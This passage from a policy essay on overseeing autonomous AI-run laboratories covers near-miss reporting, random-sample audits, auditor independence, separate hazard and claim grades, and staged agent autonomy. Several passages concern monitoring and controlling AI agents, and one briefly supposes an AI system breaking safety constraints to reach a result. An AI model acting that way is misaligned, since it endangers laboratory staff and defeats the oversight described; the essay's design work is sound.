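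Much of what could go wrong in an autonomous laboratory would not meet any of these thresholds. For example, a vessel might burst in an empty room and cause $200,000 of damage, or an interlock might block an agent's attempt to mix two incompatible chemicals. Most of the thresholds depend on harm to people, and automation keeps people away from the equipment. The same fault can therefore recur unreported until it occurs while someone is in the room.

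OSHA's process safety rule covers some near misses. An employer must begin investigating within 48 hours if an incident could reasonably have led to a catastrophic release. But the rule applies to few research laboratories, and the employer keeps the findings.

An accident at Texas Tech University in 2010 shows why small events matter. A graduate student lost three fingers when an energetic compound exploded. His research group had an informal limit of 100 milligrams, but he and another student had made about 10 grams. The Chemical Safety Board found that the research groups involved had experienced two earlier near misses, and that the university had no good system for recording such events and learning from them. An autonomous laboratory could enforce such a limit in software and report every attempt to exceed it.

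In aviation, a crash led to a system for sharing near misses. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain on its approach to Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

Since 1976, pilots have been able to report such events to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes the names and shares the lessons. The aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days, though not for crimes or accidents.

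Autonomous laboratories could use a similar system, run by a body that neither funds nor regulates them. Much of each report could come from the run record. The system would need a narrow definition of a near miss, because software may block thousands of harmless commands a year. One reasonable definition would be an event in which only the last remaining safeguard prevented an injury, a release or a serious loss. Reports that reveal a security weakness would need to stay confidential until it was fixed.

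Much of the public information about faults in autonomous laboratories comes from their developers. Ginkgo's two faulty plates and the wrong grid spacing at the New York beamline are examples, and neither hurt anyone. These cases show what kinds of faults occur but not how often, because developers choose what to publish. Injury statistics do not show the rate either, because OSHA's standard form does not record whether software chose the experiment.

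### What an audit can prove

An auditor who checks a random sample of runs can put an upper limit on the share that have faults. If the true fault rate is *p*, the probability of finding no faults in *n* runs is:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

Setting this to 5% gives the highest fault rate still consistent with a clean sample at 95% confidence, roughly 3/*n*. The table applies this bound to a campaign of 36,000 runs, assuming each check takes half an hour.

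| Runs checked, all without faults | Fault rate could still be as high as | Faulty runs that could remain | Hours of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 3,400 | 15 |
| 300 | 1% | 360 | 150 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 36 | 1,500 |

The number of runs an auditor must check hardly depends on the size of the campaign. A laboratory with a million runs would need about 300 checks, all without a fault, to show a fault rate below 1%, so auditing takes less work per run as laboratories grow. A single fault among the 300 raises the upper limit on the fault rate to about 1.6%, and the auditor would then have to check about 170 more runs without finding another fault to bring it back to 1%.

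These figures assume that the auditor recognises every fault. If the auditor notices only half of them, finding no faults in 300 runs supports a limit of 2%. The auditor also has to choose the runs at random, after they have finished. The calculation doesn't apply if the laboratory chooses them, or if all 300 come from one plate on one day.

A random sample would probably miss a rare, serious fault, so the auditor should also examine every safety stop, every override and every change to the operating envelope. These additional checks can't give a fault rate for ordinary runs.

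Some errors are visible only across many records. The consultant's article in Pharmaceutical Online describes an AI tool that graded manufacturing problems by risk. Each grade looked reasonable, and the quality team approved it. A review of several months of grades then showed that one site had never received a high-risk grade. That site did packaging, but the model had learned from a site that made sterile products, and it gave low grades when it did not find words such as "sterile". An auditor of an autonomous laboratory should likewise compare results by instrument, date and model version. In the catalyst example, grouping yields by heater might have revealed the bad calibration before the second laboratory tried the protocol.

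An auditor also needs evidence that does not come from the laboratory's control software. Purchase records, waste volumes and instrument counters are hard to falsify together. If the software's log records the use of 9 litres of a solvent but the laboratory bought and used 11, the laboratory has to explain the difference.

A clean audit shows that a laboratory followed its procedures and kept honest records, but its scientific claims may still be wrong. For example, the A-Lab could have logged every step perfectly, and its analysis of the X-ray patterns could still have been wrong.

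### Who audits and who pays

An audit costs least when a colleague does it. The FDA's rules for safety studies in animals and other laboratory tests require each laboratory to have a quality assurance unit whose members do not work on the study they inspect. The new European rules on ingredients for veterinary medicines also require an independent quality unit, according to Mondaq. Colleagues know the equipment, but they have the same employer as the people they check. An outside firm is more independent, unless it depends on the laboratory for its next contract.

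Esther Duflo and colleagues tested how much that dependence matters in an experiment with factories in Gujarat, India, published in 2013. The factories normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was above it. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accuracy. Auditors in this group were about 80% less likely to pass a factory that should have failed, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

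The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from the payment method. Factories are also easier to audit than laboratories, because a pollution reading is a single number. But laboratory auditors would have the same incentive, and the remedy would be easy to copy. Laboratories could pay into a fund held by a funder or regulator, which would assign the auditor, set the fee and have someone else recheck a few runs.

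At an illustrative $150 an hour, checking 300 runs would cost $22,500 and checking 3,000 would cost $225,000. A company with a large cloud laboratory can afford the smaller sum, but that sum could take up much of a university group's budget for a single robot. The proposed security tiers would require outside audits only in AST-2, so most small laboratories would avoid this expense.

Qualified auditors may be harder to find than the money, since they have to understand the chemistry or biology, the robots and the software. An AI model could screen every record and flag unusual ones for a person to review. It should not be the model that ran the experiments, since that model might overlook its own mistakes, and people should still check a random sample of the records that are not flagged.

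Small laboratories could also audit each other, which would require little more than travel and time. Two groups that always audit each other have a reason to be lenient, so a third party, such as their funder, should assign the pairs and change them every year.

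## Joining the two scales

Qualified auditors are hard to find, and the argument for proportionate oversight begins with this shortage:

1. Expert attention is scarce.
2. The harm that attention can avert in the laboratory rises with the hazard.
3. The harm from a false claim rises with the number of people who rely on it.
4. Attention should therefore go where it averts the most harm.

### Where an hour of attention does most good

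Automation reduces the work of producing research results more than the work of judging them. Yao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a New Paradigm of Scientific Discovery with Socialized Artificial Intelligence*, warn that well-written but weakly supported results could use up reviewers' time, replication capacity and access to instruments. This argument assumes that reviewers' attention is scarce, which would no longer be true if AI models could do the reviewing. Yao and colleagues plan to test part of this with 50 students, half of whom will get AI feedback while reviewing papers, but they had not yet obtained ethics approval or begun recruiting when the paper was written. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, considers review by another language model insufficient because claims about nature must be tested by experiment.

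Attention also averts harm only if it improves the outcome. King cites a 2024 analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. When the AI was better than the person, adding the person often made the results worse. Extra review may also add little where other protections are in place. The X-rays in a beamline hutch are a severe hazard, but the door is interlocked, so a second person watching it would avert almost no harm. A high hazard is therefore a reason to look for useful oversight, but it does not show that more review will help.

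The third premise is easier to quantify. The independent replication costs $50,000 and has a 9% chance of exposing a false result. If three laboratories would each lose $2,000 by relying on a false result, the replication averts $540 of expected loss. If 400 laboratories would, it averts $72,000, which is more than it costs. Software may soon rely on claims too. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues think verification will matter more once one laboratory's results feed another laboratory's agents, which could act on a false result before any scientist has read it.

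More hazardous campaigns should get more hours of review, but the hours need not be strictly proportional to hazard. Suppose a safety expert has 40 hours to divide between two campaigns, one that makes explosive intermediates and one that improves a buffer. Without review, the expected loss is $20,000 for the explosives and $500 for the buffer. If each hour of review removes a fifth of the remaining expected loss, the first hour averts $4,000 on the explosives or $100 on the buffer. The expert should spend the first 17 hours on the explosives. An 18th hour there would avert only $90, so it should go to the buffer instead. The best split of the 40 hours is 28 for the explosives and 12 for the buffer, even though the expected loss without review is 40 times as large for the explosives.

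Taken alone, this reasoning would let a laboratory leave a technician in serious danger because the same hours could save more money elsewhere. Safety law rightly forbids that. Basic protection for people comes first, and only the remaining attention should be divided in proportion to hazard and significance.

### Different duties at different times

Hazard and claim significance call for different duties because their harms occur at different times. A vessel can explode during the run, whether or not anyone believes the result. A false claim does harm when somebody relies on it, and until then the laboratory can withdraw it. An interlock can protect a technician during the run but cannot show that a measured yield is right. Replication can check the yield, but it happens too late to protect the technician in the original run.

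Hazard should therefore determine who permits a run, what stops it and how often someone inspects the equipment. Claim significance should determine how strong the evidence must be, how much the laboratory discloses and who replicates the result before others rely on it.

Record-keeping should not depend on either grade, because nobody knows at the start which run will produce an important result. The laboratory should also settle its controls and analysis before it sees the data. Yao and colleagues built this into BLAZE, their software for running research projects with AI agents. An approved plan in BLAZE fixes the comparison, the measure of success, the statistics and the stopping conditions before any experiment begins.

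BLAZE also matches the wording of a claim to the evidence behind it. In one project, its agents tested a method for recognising inaccurate runs of a neural network that estimates the hardness of an ice shelf. The method separated accurate from inaccurate runs perfectly, but the test covered only 36 runs at one setting. A draft sentence credited the method with "superior performance". BLAZE's checks limited the sentence to the benchmark and setting tested, and added that tests of robustness and uncertainty were still pending. A laboratory can do this for every claim with little effort, and it lowers the claim's significance to a level the evidence can support.

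The two scales are hardest to separate when someone acts on a result immediately. If a doctor will use tonight's readings to choose a drug, releasing them is a hazardous step, and the evidence supporting them has to be ready first. Replicating a result can also add to the hazard, as it would with a modified virus.

### Four laboratories

Four invented cases show how the duties differ:

| Case | Hazard duties, before and during the run | Claim duties, before others rely on the result |
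|---|---|---|
| A buffer raises an enzyme's yield by 4% | One approval for the campaign; software limits on volumes and total waste; ordinary inspections | Repeat of the best recipe; a statement of how many recipes the agent tried |
| An inert ceramic seems to superconduct at room temperature | As for the buffer | Announcement only as an anomaly; search for faults; raw data to outside experts; confirmation elsewhere by a different method |
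| An agent measures the yield of a known reaction with an explosive product | A chemist's approval for each plan with a dangerous step; a physical cap on quantity; an independent, tested stop; the safety office's agreement to any restart; reports of near misses | As for the buffer |
| A drug combination kills one patient's tumour cells, and the laboratory calls it a treatment | Ethics review; biosafety precautions; checks before an agent joins datasets; a person's approval before the last tissue is used | A fixed, validated procedure in a certified laboratory; confirmation elsewhere; a clinical trial before anyone offers it as a treatment for other patients |

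The ceramic needs no more protection at the bench than the buffer does. The danger is that a mistaken claim about it might lead hundreds of physicists to drop their own work. This happened in 2023, when a Korean team announced that a lead compound called LK-99 superconducted at room temperature. Other laboratories soon traced the sudden drop in its resistance to an impurity, copper sulfide. Repeating the resistance measurement on the same pellet would have shown the same drop. A superconductor also expels magnetic fields, so a magnetic measurement on a purer sample was a much better test.

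An error of a few percentage points in the yield of the explosive product would waste an afternoon of the next chemist's time. An independent replication would expose more people to the explosive to confirm a number of little importance. The low claim grade therefore improves safety, because a second laboratory does not have to run the reaction.

The patient case has high grades on both scales, and the duties depend on exactly what the laboratory claims. A careful assay can support the modest claim that the drugs killed these cells. The claim that they will help this patient is much stronger, and the claim that they treat this kind of cancer is stronger still. Only about one in twenty cancer drugs that enter clinical trials is approved, although most of the drugs that enter had looked good in cells. A doctor whose patient has no other options may reasonably act on weaker evidence, since there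 is less to lose, but that does not entitle the laboratory to word its claim more strongly.

Either grade can change during a campaign. The hazard grade rises if the agent requests to add a toxic solvent to the buffer, and the claim grade rises if the new buffer doubles the yield of every enzyme tested.

### Adding grades or taking the highest

Administrators may prefer a single number. Suppose each scale runs from 1 to 4:

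| Case | Hazard | Claim | Sum | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Ceramic | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Explosive product | 4 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Patient's tumour | 3 | 4 | 7 | 4 |

Both methods give the ceramic and the explosive the same number, although the two cases have almost no special duties in common. An office that saw only a 5 or a 4 would either send a safety officer to watch a harmless pellet or ask for independent replication of an unremarkable yield. The laboratory should keep the hazard grade and the claim grade separate.

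The hazard scale has to combine several hazards, such as fire, infection, misuse and loss of privacy. Adding or averaging their scores lets a good score hide a bad one. BLAZE avoids this with what Yao and colleagues call non-compensatory gates. A hypothesis must pass six gates before it is tested experimentally: novelty, significance, falsifiability, feasibility, readiness of the evidence, and ethical and operational risk. Suppose a project scores 9, 9, 9, 8 and 8 out of 10 on the first five and 2 on risk, where a higher score is safer. Its average is 7.5, so it would pass an average threshold of 7. If each gate has a threshold of 7, the project fails on risk, however important the question is. The researchers then have to add safeguards, get a person's approval, narrow the project or end it.

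The principle is sound, but it rests on reasoning rather than a record of prevented accidents. Yao and colleagues have used BLAZE only for computational research, and they do not claim that it makes research more reliable in general. AI agents assign the scores, and users can adjust the threshold at each gate, so a team could approve a dangerous project by loosening the risk threshold. In a physical laboratory, someone outside the project should set that threshold.

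It is better to set each duty by the highest grade among the hazards it controls than by the laboratory's highest grade overall. Otherwise, one severe hazard could bring in every strict duty on the list, and a laboratory with sensitive patient data and harmless chemicals would have to install a blast shield it does not need. Under the better rule, the privacy grade determines the limits on data access, and the grade for explosive energy determines the shielding. If several hazards have high grades, someone should also check how their controls interact, because a door that locks to contain an infection could trap people in a fire.

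A laboratory should add amounts of the same thing. If ten campaigns each keep 2 litres of a flammable solvent in one room, the laboratory should grade the fire hazard of all 20 litres.

King suggests that an AI system choose experiments by weighing their expected scientific value against cost, safety and environmental risk. On its own, that method would let a valuable enough experiment outweigh any danger. It works well for choosing among experiments that all fall within the hazard limits, but it should not set those limits. King himself would count a correct result as a failure if the system broke safety constraints to get it.

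### Raising autonomy on evidence

The grades also affect how much an agent may do alone. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues propose that an agent's autonomy match the cost, risk and reversibility of the action, and rise only as auditable evidence of reliability accumulates. Choosing the next point in a scan of an inert film is cheap, safe and reversible, so an agent could do it alone from the first day. Using up the last of a tissue sample may be just as cheap and safe, but it is irreversible. King proposes similar criteria, adds uncertainty to them, and wants explicit human authorisation for any hazardous or irreversible action.

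Publication is also hard to reverse, as the A-Lab's correction showed, so the roadmap's principle can apply to claims as well. An agent in a harmless laboratory might run experiments overnight without approval but still need a person's agreement before announcing its findings.

Yao and colleagues set out four stages for extending BLAZE from computers to physical laboratories:

| Stage | What the system may do | Main evidence required | What people approve |
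|---|---|---|---|
| D0 | Literature review, computation, simulation and drafting | Traceable sources, code, data and results | Scope, claims, resources and release |
| D1 | Check laboratory protocols without moving equipment | The D0 record, expert review, a hazard analysis and an offline test | The protocol and any step towards a physical run |
| D2 | Operate equipment under supervision within fixed limits | A validated protocol, calibration and tests of interlocks and anomaly detection | Each run and its limits |
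| D3 | Adapt experiments by itself within a low-risk envelope | Repeated success at D2 and an independent safety review | The envelope and any exceptions |

People would still control stopping and restarting at D2 and D3. Only D0 exists so far, and the other levels are planned. Promotion is never automatic, and evidence from one instrument or class of hazard does not count towards another. This seems right, because never having spilled a buffer is little evidence that a robot can safely handle a powder that ignites when scraped.

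This strictness requires many more runs. A laboratory with five instruments and three classes of hazard has 15 combinations, so showing an incident rate below 1% for each would take about 4,500 clean runs instead of 300. If two pumps are identical, the laboratory might reasonably accept a shorter record of clean runs for the second, provided it tests the interlocks on both.

No practical record of safe runs is long enough to show that a severe accident is sufficiently unlikely. Showing that explosions happen in fewer than one run in 10,000 would take about 30,000 clean runs, or 60 years at 500 runs a year. A good record can justify giving an agent more freedom when the worst outcome is a ruined plate, but when an accident could kill someone, the case for autonomy has to rest on physical limits that make the accident impossible or contain it, and D3 is rightly confined to low-risk work.

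A laboratory also has to be able to take autonomy away. At D3 the system must stop if an instrument drifts, a safety device trips or conditions move outside those already tested. When the AI model is replaced with a new version, the agent should return to supervised runs, since the old record comes from a different system.

### Objections

**Laboratories will misgrade their own work.** A laboratory saves money by understating its hazards. It also has a reason to describe the same result as a breakthrough to investors and as a routine finding to whoever decides on replication. A simple remedy is to grade the claim by the strongest wording the laboratory uses anywhere, including in its press release.

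Someone without a stake in the project should grade its hazards, and an inspector should regrade a random sample of laboratories. If understating a hazard saves $20,000 a year and inspectors regrade one laboratory in ten, the penalty has to exceed $200,000 to make cheating unprofitable on average. A penalty that large could ruin a university group. Regrading half of the laboratories would lower the threshold to $40,000 but require five times as many inspectors. Graders will still make honest mistakes, so when two of them disagree, the higher grade should stand until they resolve it.

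**Work can be split to stay under a threshold.** A team limited to 1 gram of an explosive per campaign could run ten campaigns of 0.9 grams each and store 9 grams in one cabinet. The limit should therefore apply to the total the site holds or makes across all campaigns. Claims can be split too. A company might publish three modest papers, on a drug's target, its effect on cells and its effect on mice, and then combine them in an advertisement for a cure. The combined claim needs its own grade, separate from those of the three papers.

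This reply fails when a customer divides a harmful project among several companies, a problem that the biological security tiers do not solve either.

Nobody can grade an unknown hazard, which is a serious problem for laboratories that search for new compounds. A safety grade based on known chemistry may be wrong for the compounds the agent is exploring. Simulation can reject impossible protocols, but as King points out, it cannot reveal a phenomenon that the model leaves out.

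The laboratory can still limit the damage by using small amounts. If an unknown compound released as much energy as TNT, 10 milligrams would release about 42 joules, roughly the energy of a 1-kilogram weight dropped from 4 metres, which a shield can contain. Ten grams would release a thousand times as much. The agent should therefore start every unfamiliar reaction at the milligram scale, and a chemist should review the measured heat and pressure before allowing each tenfold increase. Because a few milligrams of some compounds can kill, an unidentified product should also stay inside ventilated equipment until someone identifies it.

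Low-hazard laboratories can account for most serious injuries if there are enough of them. Suppose 1,000 low-hazard laboratories each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious injury in a year, and ten high-hazard laboratories each have a 1 in 1,000 chance. The expected number of serious injuries a year is 0.1 in the low-hazard group and 0.01 in the high-hazard group, so oversight that concentrates on the high-hazard laboratories would neglect most of them.

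Inspecting every laboratory equally is still a poor approach. If ten hours of inspection halved the risk at any laboratory, preventing one injury would take 200,000 hours in the low-hazard group and 20,000 in the high-hazard group. But suppose a manufacturer spent 500 hours designing a better guard for a robot that all the low-hazard laboratories use, and the guard also halved their risk. In its first year, the guard would prevent injuries at a rate of one per 10,000 hours of design work, and it would keep preventing them in later years. Regulators should therefore count injuries and near misses across the whole low-hazard group and correct common faults in the equipment.

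The two scales keep many small laboratories from bearing too much of the burden, because a small group with harmless work and modest claims has few duties beyond keeping good records. A small group that works with explosives gets no such relief, and it shouldn't, because a small budget doesn't make an explosion less dangerous.

Sharing equipment can reduce the cost of oversight. *Automated Biomedical Research Laboratories* recommends that institutions first try an automated platform inside an existing shared facility and compare its results with the manual method before expanding it. It also notes that one cloud platform can serve many scientists, including those at smaller institutions, while central staff handle validation and data governance. If oversight of a platform cost $60,000 a year, 20 groups sharing it equally would each pay $3,000. They would still need good network connections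 and people who can write protocols for the machines. King adds that cloud laboratories suit established operations better than custom-built apparatus. A group with unusual hazardous equipment may therefore have to pay for its own oversight or get help from its funder.

### Who has adopted both scales

It is unclear whether any funder, facility or regulator applies both scales to autonomous laboratories. Internal policies are often unpublished, so an example could exist without being well known.

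Among rules in use, the clinical trial guideline E6(R3) comes closest to joining the two scales, since it covers both risk and the importance of the data. But importance there means how much the data matter to one trial, not how surprising or influential a finding would be. The Common Rule also covers both harm and importance, but it allows importance to justify more risk, whereas the scale described here requires more evidence for more important claims. The FDA's credibility framework for AI models is still a draft. The accelerator order and the OSHA standards grade by hazard and do not cover whether findings are true.

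Proposals have gone further than rules in joining the two scales. *Automated Biomedical Research Laboratories* recommends independent review for workflows that are either high-impact or close to patient care. This comes close to using both scales, although the paper does not define "high-impact". Ferreira da Silva and colleagues added four milestones to their roadmap in July 2026. Two concern verification and reproducibility, a third concerns screening at the point where digital designs become physical experiments, and the fourth concerns the identity and governance of agents that work across institutions. The first three are due in the roadmap's first year and the fourth in its second.

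Ferreira da Silva and colleagues invite any national programme to adopt their roadmap's milestones, and cite the Genesis Mission, the US government's programme for AI in science, as evidence that this is feasible. The mission's consortium has formed working groups on robotics, data standards, model validation and computing. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues match these groups to four parts of the roadmap, including trust and verification, but match none to safety and governance. The consortium may handle safety elsewhere, but the people running a separate safety process would still have to share their grades with those who validate the results.
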